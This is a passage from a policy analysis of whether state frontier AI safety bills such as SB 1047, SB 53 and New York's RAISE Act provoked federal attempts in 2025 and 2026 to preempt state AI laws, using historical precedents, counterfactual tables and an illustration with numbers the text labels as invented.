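However, companies passed up chances to get one national rule. Alvarez points to two recent federal privacy bills, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the American Privacy Rights Act. Both would have overridden some state privacy laws and kept others, and the companies that complained of a patchwork of state laws often opposed them. This history fits better if the companies wanted few rules from anyone. The privacy bills would have created a demanding national law, while the moratorium would have given companies ten years with neither state nor federal rules. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that Cruz and Scalise both pushed for preemption in 2025 without a meaningful federal standard. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy,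 Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, state legislators answering Frazier and Thierer assumed that a federal law "with teeth" was unlikely.

A long-standing preference for federal preemption cannot by itself explain why Congress came so close to overriding state AI laws in 2025. Republicans also held both houses and the presidency in 2018, when California passed its privacy law, and they did not override it. The difference is partly that they lost the House that November and had little time, and partly that Obernolte did not want to repeat the delay over privacy. The fight over SB 1047 may have contributed by giving investors a lobbying operation and a ready set of arguments. Thierer had objected to state AI rules before Wiener introduced the bill, so the bill did not create the preference for preemption, but it may well have made people willing to spend money on promoting it.

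### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied when Congress overrode state rules on new technologies over the past century. Congress rarely did so without replacing them with a federal rule, and differences between state laws were seldom enough to make it act. The industry also had to be truly national, and the major laws usually had support from both parties.

Car emissions are the best-known case. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. Manufacturers opposed them at first, then argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need to follow. They could accept two standards but not more, so they asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules. In 1965 Congress allowed the federal government to set emission limits, and in 1967 it overrode the states' rules but let California seek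 waivers.

Food companies also sought federal preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering nutrition labels. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was needed, and state leaders feared that federal rules would be weak. The administration accepted preemption after members of Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

The labelling of genetically modified food is the closest case to a single state provoking Congress. A 2014 Vermont law required labels, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed an act that replaced it with a much weaker national standard. No other state had a labelling law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Many experts also thought the labels would mislead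 people.

In May 2025 the Colorado act looked more like Vermont's law than any frontier bill did, because it had already been enacted and other states had copies pending. By December the frontier laws fitted this pattern too. The car manufacturers' history suggests that a second state matters more than the first, which would make the RAISE Act more likely than SB 53 to have alarmed developers. However, the Carnegie Endowment found in July that the leading frontier bills had converged on transparency, partly because of the row over SB 1047, so developers faced milder rules than they had in 2024. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* says that SB 1047's old opponents "shrugged and accepted" SB 53, though Sacks plainly had not accepted it.

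The study can't show how often industries that ask for preemption get it, because its examples are mostly ones in which Congress acted, and nobody has counted the requests that failed. It does suggest that the number of state bills alone was not enough to cause the push, since many earlier industries faced differing state laws for years without a federal ban. The moratorium also looks very unusual beside the earlier cases, because it would have replaced state law with nothing. Congress never passed it, as the history would predict. The House did, which is surprising, but mostly explained by the moratorium's place in the president's budget bill.

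### Removing one cause at a time

The tables below remove one cause at a time and leave everything else in 2024 and 2025 unchanged. "Yes" means the fact would be hard to explain without that cause, "partly" means some of it would be, and "no" means the other known causes are enough to explain it. Removing the volume of state AI bills means keeping the frontier and discrimination bills and removing most of the others.

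For the moratorium:

| Known fact | Unexplained without frontier bills? | Unexplained without discrimination laws? | Unexplained without the volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and others drafted a federal bill against state rules on models in 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Governor Polis asked Congress to preempt state AI laws | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI asked for relief from 781 bills and named SB 1047 | Partly | No | Partly |
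| Obernolte said the number of bills lent urgency | No | No | Yes |
| The text covered automated decision systems | No | Partly | No |
| Retailers' and landlords' groups wrote in for the hearing | No | Partly | No |
| The text contained no federal rules | No | No | No |
| The House passed the ban in May 2025 | No | No | No |

Every column has a "no" for the vote itself. Republicans had a budget bill, a committee with a deadline, and a member who had long wanted preemption and did not want to repeat the privacy fight. Removing any one of the three sets of state bills would not change those facts. Automated decision systems are marked only "partly" because 17 states' privacy laws also dealt with them, and the committee had been studying privacy that spring.

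Without the frontier bills, lobbying would have changed the most. Andreessen Horowitz would not have spent the summer of 2024 fighting a state bill, and the requests of March 2025 would have lacked their most alarming example. Whether the ban would still have reached the committee's text depends on how much prompting the committee needed. Van Beek's account suggests that the White House's invitation would have drawn requests for preemption anyway. The anonymous lobbyist who called the provision an Andreessen Horowitz "fluke" gives more reason to doubt that a ban would have followed. Some kind of ban still looks more likely than not, but this is a judgement about private conversations that few people have described on the record.

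Without the Colorado act and its copies, backers of the federal push would have lost a Democratic governor who agreed with them, and Evans would have had no state law to attack. SB 1047 could have filled some of that gap, because Newsom, another Democrat, expressed doubts when he vetoed it. Without so many state bills, Obernolte would have lost the reason he gave for hurrying, and he might have waited for the separate AI bill that Cruz was planning. But state legislators had introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and Congress had done nothing, so the rise to a thousand bills can't have been decisive on its own.

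The push seems much less likely to have come if neither the frontier bills nor the discrimination laws had existed. More than 900 bills would have been left, most of them the kind that Frazier thought states were entitled to pass. Companies would have had little reason to ask Congress to stop study committees and rules for schools. Either group of bills was probably enough to turn the old preference for light regulation into a push for federal override, which is why removing only one seems to change so little.

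The order gives different results:

| Known fact | Unexplained without frontier bills? | Unexplained without discrimination laws? | Unexplained without the volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence-bill attempt reportedly aimed at New York and California | Partly | No | No |
| Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target | Yes | No | No |
| The draft attacked SB 53 and "fear-based" regulation | Yes | No | No |
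| The order sought a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Yes | No | No |
| The order attacked laws that alter "truthful outputs" | No | Yes | No |
| The signed text named Colorado's act | No | Yes | No |
| Sacks cited more than 1,000 bills at the signing | No | No | Yes |
| Trump signed an order in December | Partly | No | No |

The frontier bills explain more of the defence bill attempt than of the moratorium. The defence bill is marked "partly" because the same reports may also refer to California's chatbot law. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that for months the White House had dealt with national security risks from AI "primarily by attempting to preempt state AI safety laws". This describes how the administration handled one kind of risk, so it doesn't show that safety laws were its main complaint about the states.

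It is harder to tell whether the frontier bills led Trump to sign the order. Leicht thought in November that the leaked draft was meant to frighten Congress into acting, and predicted that a slightly weaker version would follow to spare Republicans embarrassment. A weaker version did follow, but only after House leaders had dropped preemption from the defence bill, so Trump did not sign it just to move that bill along. The administration had promised pressure on the states in its July plan, before SB 53 passed, and the failure in Congress left an order as the obvious next step. But without frontier bills, Sacks would have had much less of a quarrel with Anthropic, and the White House had already shelved the idea of an order several times when he proposed it. An order would still have been likely in the following months, but less certain to come in December.

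Without the frontier bills, the contents of the federal push would have been quite different. Conservatives circulated a rival draft aimed only at "woke state AI laws", which was close to what the order would have been in that case. That draft would have kept the dispute with Colorado and would not have needed a federal disclosure standard for AI models. Without Colorado's act, by contrast, the White House would have had to defend the order to Republican governors using SB 53 as its main example, and some of those governors wanted AI safeguards themselves.

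## What this means for judging the strategy of passing state laws

A campaign for a state frontier AI law may provoke a federal preemption push that would not otherwise have come, or it may lose its law to a push that was coming anyway. Only the first is a harm caused by seeking frontier bills.

In the bakery example, suppose the state legislature was always going to ban town rules on bakeries. Alder adopts its oven rule and loses it a year later. Alder has wasted some effort, but Birch would have lost its hiring rule anyway. If Alder's draft instead led to the ban, Alder has also caused Birch and every other town to lose their bakery rules.

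A campaign for a state AI law has less to gain if Congress may soon override the law, even if the campaign did nothing to provoke the federal push. A campaign that does provoke the push also harms people who took no part in it, such as the supporters of a child safety law in another state.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The frontier bills make a federal push more likely, which adds to the risk that states lose the power to enforce their AI laws. A push succeeds here if it takes away that power. If the bills do not change a push's chance of success, the added risk is the increase in the chance of a push multiplied by the chance that a push succeeds. Every number in the table is invented.

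| Case | Chance of a push without, then with, the bills | Chance that a push succeeds | Risk to state powers without, then with, the bills | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push likely anyway | 80%, 90% | 20% | 16%, 18% | 2 points |
| B: push unlikely otherwise | 30%, 90% | 20% | 6%, 18% | 12 points |
| C: as A, but pushes succeed more often | 80%, 90% | 40% | 32%, 36% | 4 points |
| D: as A, but the bills help the push succeed | 80%, 90% | 20%, rising to 25% | 16%, 22.5% | 6.5 points |
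| E: as A, but the bills help its opponents | 80%, 90% | 20%, falling to 17% | 16%, 15.3% | −0.7 points |

The added risk of a successful push depends most on how likely a push would have been without the bills. Lowering that chance from 80 to 30 percent multiplies the added risk by six, from two percentage points to twelve, while doubling the push's chance of success only doubles it. Suppose a campaigner thinks the frontier laws, allowing for the chance that they never pass or don't last, are worth a twentieth of what the states would lose to a successful push. The laws would then justify up to five points of added risk, so the campaigner would pursue them at two points but not at twelve.

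Most of the evidence suggests the starting chance was high. Obernolte wanted some form of preemption in 2024, Thierer objected to state AI rules before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Polis asked Congress to step in because of a discrimination law. The best evidence for a low starting chance is the anonymous lobbyist's claim that the moratorium was an Andreessen Horowitz "fluke". If the ban got into the budget bill because one firm asked for it, and the firm asked because of the fight over SB 1047, case B is closer to the truth.

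Cases D and E show that when a federal push is likely anyway, the state bills' effect on whether it succeeds can matter more than their effect on whether it happens. The bills probably had little effect on the push's success in the summer of 2025. Blackburn abandoned her own compromise because it might let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025), and the senators she joined hardly mentioned frontier bills. By November, about 80 House Democrats were citing SB 53 as a law worth keeping, which fits case E slightly better than case D.

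The success rate of attempts in Congress to override state AI laws is hard to estimate. Both attempts in 2025 failed, but two attempts with even odds of success would both fail a quarter of the time. The history of earlier technologies is better evidence. Congress rarely overrode state rules on them without putting a federal rule in their place.

The illustration leaves out any harm from an unsuccessful federal push. The December order did not override any state laws, but it might still have led legislators to weaken or drop bills.

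### Why New York weakened the RAISE Act

The frontier laws have survived so far. The moratorium failed, SB 53 took effect, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier law, after its House passed the bill unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

The clearest loss was in New York, where Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53. Her proposal dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and a clause on distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that legislators had written the clause to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. Legislators then won back part of what they had lost. The signed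 law requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours if they reasonably believe one has occurred, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

Federal pressure could have influenced Hochul's rewrite of the bill. She sent it to the legislature on 9 December, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, two days before Trump signed the order. But a draft of the order had leaked in November, and on 8 December Trump had announced that he would sign one. That day Hochul told reporters it "would be devastating" if Washington took away states' ability to protect their citizens. WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reported that she acknowledged the order was now part of her decision-making. Her acknowledgement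 is the best evidence that federal pressure played a part, though she did not say which way it influenced her.

The evidence for industry pressure is stronger. AI companies had already been asking for SB 53's language. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, and the super PAC Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores and the RAISE Act in the week of the rewrite. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but her spokesperson denied that campaign money affected her decisions. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Bores also blamed the technology companies. He had an incentive to do so, because they were funding opposition to his run for Congress.

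Hochul's own reason was that the bill lacked specificity. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, call her signature "an ostensible act of defiance" towards the order. Copying SB 53 would have been a poor way to placate the White House, whose draft order had attacked SB 53 by name, but it was a good way to answer companies that complained about a patchwork of state laws. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, said that matching California would create "a de facto national standard".

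Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before there was any threat of a federal moratorium or order, and its successor, SB 53, was much weaker. Evidently, a Democratic governor with a large technology industry to please could resist a strong frontier bill without federal pressure. New York would probably have softened the RAISE Act without the order, though the order may have given the companies more leverage. The American Prospect described companies lobbying in Washington and Albany at once, and suggested that weakening the RAISE Act could make Trump's effort unnecessary.

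The super PAC's campaign against Bores is a drawback of seeking a frontier bill whether or not the federal government preempts state laws, so campaigners should count it separately from the risk of preemption.

### Bills that legislators dropped

The order did deter legislators in several states, mostly from bills that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Louisiana is the clearest case. Six legislators from both parties confirmed that they were shelving seven AI bills, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). The bills covered, among other things, health insurance decisions, the copying of artists' work, disclosure in hiring, and chatbots that talk to children. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, said that Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked him to drop two. "As much as I like the bill, rural Louisiana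 needs that broadband money," he said. Legislators had filed these bills at least two months after the order and shelved them after the governor's office intervened, so the order alone had not deterred them.

Cliff Hayes, who chairs the technology committee in Virginia's House of Delegates, cited the $1.48 billion of broadband money the state had at stake when he explained to WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) why he had turned his bill into a study. The bill would have set up a system for certifying trustworthy AI providers. The study is probably the measure on "independent verification organizations" that Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted. The Great American AI Act would have used organisations of this kind to audit frontier developers, so Hayes's bill came closer to frontier regulation than anything reported from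 Louisiana.

In Missouri, senators worried that a bill on liability for harm caused by AI would cost the state $900 million. The administration may have meant to target fewer laws than they feared. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) quoted an official at the federal broadband agency who said it was looking at only a "handful" of state laws, those directly affecting "the development and success of AI". Her description fits a frontier AI law better than a law on health insurance, but the agency had not published its rules, so a cautious legislator had reason to drop either kind of bill.

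The Florida case is less certain. CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures* reported that the state's House refused to take up DeSantis's AI bill as a special session opened, with Speaker Daniel Perez citing Trump's order, and that the Senate then supported the bill by 37 votes to 1. But Perez had been fighting DeSantis on many other issues for a year, according to WLRN's *DeSantis and Florida's House Differ on AI Legislation* (2026), and the order gave him a respectable reason to refuse the governor again.

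Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed in writing, is the only frontier AI bill known to have died after direct federal pressure. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still won a Republican primary four months later, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Legislators elsewhere kept introducing AI bills. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists frontier bills in six states in 2026, including Nebraska and Tennessee, both run by Republicans. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, in an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who sponsored a chatbot bill, told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government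 was doing (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

Most state bills fail in any year, so these cases cannot show how many more would have passed without the order. They do show that the order harmed Louisiana patients whose insurers use AI to decide claims, and who had no part in the argument over bioweapons. The frontier campaign contributed to that harm if it provoked the order, but not if the order was coming anyway.

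### If frontier bills were the main cause: ask for less

Campaigners who think SB 1047 provoked the federal push would naturally conclude that they should seek narrower laws. Route Fifty quotes Wiener describing his own course in similar terms: "We tried one approach, the governor vetoed it, and now we try another approach." Companies that fought SB 1047 spoke politely about SB 53.

But narrower bills have satisfied companies more than they have satisfied officials. The White House objected to both SB 53 and Utah's similar bill. Some critics oppose any state bill, however narrow. The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) argued that any state action on AI safety causes fragmentation, which "harms innovation by definition". The think tank also predicted that other states would copy California's idea but change the details. That was only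 partly right, since New York's final law follows SB 53 closely and a Massachusetts bill reproduced SB 53's text.

Less demanding laws also achieve less. Bullock, who favours frontier regulation, notes that Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Copying the law in other states adds little, because the large developers must already obey it in California. Lapowsky writes that the main difference would be a second attorney general able to punish violators.

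A weak law may also limit what other states will pass, though Bores took the final RAISE Act as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Illinois supports his view, since its legislators added independent audits and still won nearly every vote. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that safety advocates had seemed ready to spend the year implementing California's law instead.

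### If discrimination laws were the main cause: keep away from them

If the Colorado act, rather than the frontier bills, provoked the federal push, frontier campaigners would do well to draft separate bills, find Republican sponsors, and stay out of coalitions that also want rules on hiring and lending. Experience in Illinois and Utah suggests that a frontier bill on its own can win Republican votes.

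Campaigners for frontier AI bills can distance themselves from Colorado's law, but they cannot repeal it, and a ban as broad as the moratorium would cover their bills anyway. Distancing themselves would also lose them allies they have needed, because the people who saved the frontier bills in the summer of 2025 were mostly defending other laws. Leicht points out that it was easy to unite child safety groups and labour unions against a ten-year moratorium because it would have overridden "everyone's favorite idea".

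Leicht nevertheless thinks safety advocates should not rely on this coalition in the long term. Groups that want protection for children or jobs have little reason to push for frontier rules, and when a bill has to be cut back to pass, the frontier clause is the easiest to drop. Leicht also fears that the super PACs will make it politically risky to work with frontier advocates, so that other groups start meeting without them. The coalition can block a federal ban much more easily than it can pass a frontier law, so whether advocates should leave depends partly on which of the two they need more.

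### If the push was coming anyway: trade preemption for a federal standard

If industry and Republican leaders would have sought preemption even without the state frontier AI bills, holding those bills back would not have prevented it. In that case, campaigners should get state laws passed while they can, and may want to trade them for a federal standard before Congress overrides them without offering anything in return.

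Leicht argued for such an exchange before the 2026 midterms. Congress would override some state AI laws, beyond those on frontier safety, and enact narrow but strong federal frontier rules. Writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, because safety advocates would be risking their alliances for something they already had. Leicht thought they would need at least light testing of models before release, or rules that apply to the largest developers as companies.

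Bullock's argument is about what states are able to do. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and he expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. The Great American AI Act would have given a federal agency the power to license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. He would accept overriding only the states' frontier AI laws in return for federal rules on the same subjects.

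He still judged the June draft harmful on balance because he thought it would override much more. He expected courts to ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating AI development, whatever its wording. If so, the draft would also override parts of a Texas AI law, Colorado's rewritten act and perhaps some laws on children's chatbots, along with stronger laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the same preemption "extremely narrow". Trahan's November revision, which lets stronger state laws stand, would address much of his objection.

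The value of a trade also depends on what Washington offers. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on the White House's March 2026 proposal, rejects the proposal because it would override state laws "in the most important places" and replace them with essentially nothing.

The case for a trade depends on how likely a push is to succeed if advocates refuse, and on how much state law they would lose, not on who provoked the push. If success is unlikely, advocates have little reason to make concessions for protection. State laws help them bargain either way. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, so a campaign that may have helped bring on the push also supplied some of the rules Congress might enact instead.

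### What the sponsors could have foreseen

The moratorium's 99 to 1 defeat does not show that seeking frontier bills was wise. In case B, the bills add twelve percentage points of risk, yet four in five federal pushes still fail, so sponsors who took that risk and avoided a ban were lucky. Likewise, a sweeping federal ban on state AI laws in 2027 would not prove that the sponsors were reckless, because Congress might have passed it without their bills.

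Later events that no one could reasonably have predicted in 2024 have also changed the stakes, and sponsors of state bills deserve neither credit nor blame for them. Bullock traces the new federal interest in frontier safety to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trahan cited Mythos as her reason for supporting a federal bill. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public.

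The sponsors also had different information when they acted. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he could have known that companies like federal preemption, that Congress had failed to pass a privacy law, and that one think-tank scholar wanted states kept out of AI. He could not have known who would control Congress a year later. New York's legislators had a much clearer warning, because they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, five months after the order. Their bill could not provoke a push that was already under way, so the main risk left to weigh was that it might help the push succeed.
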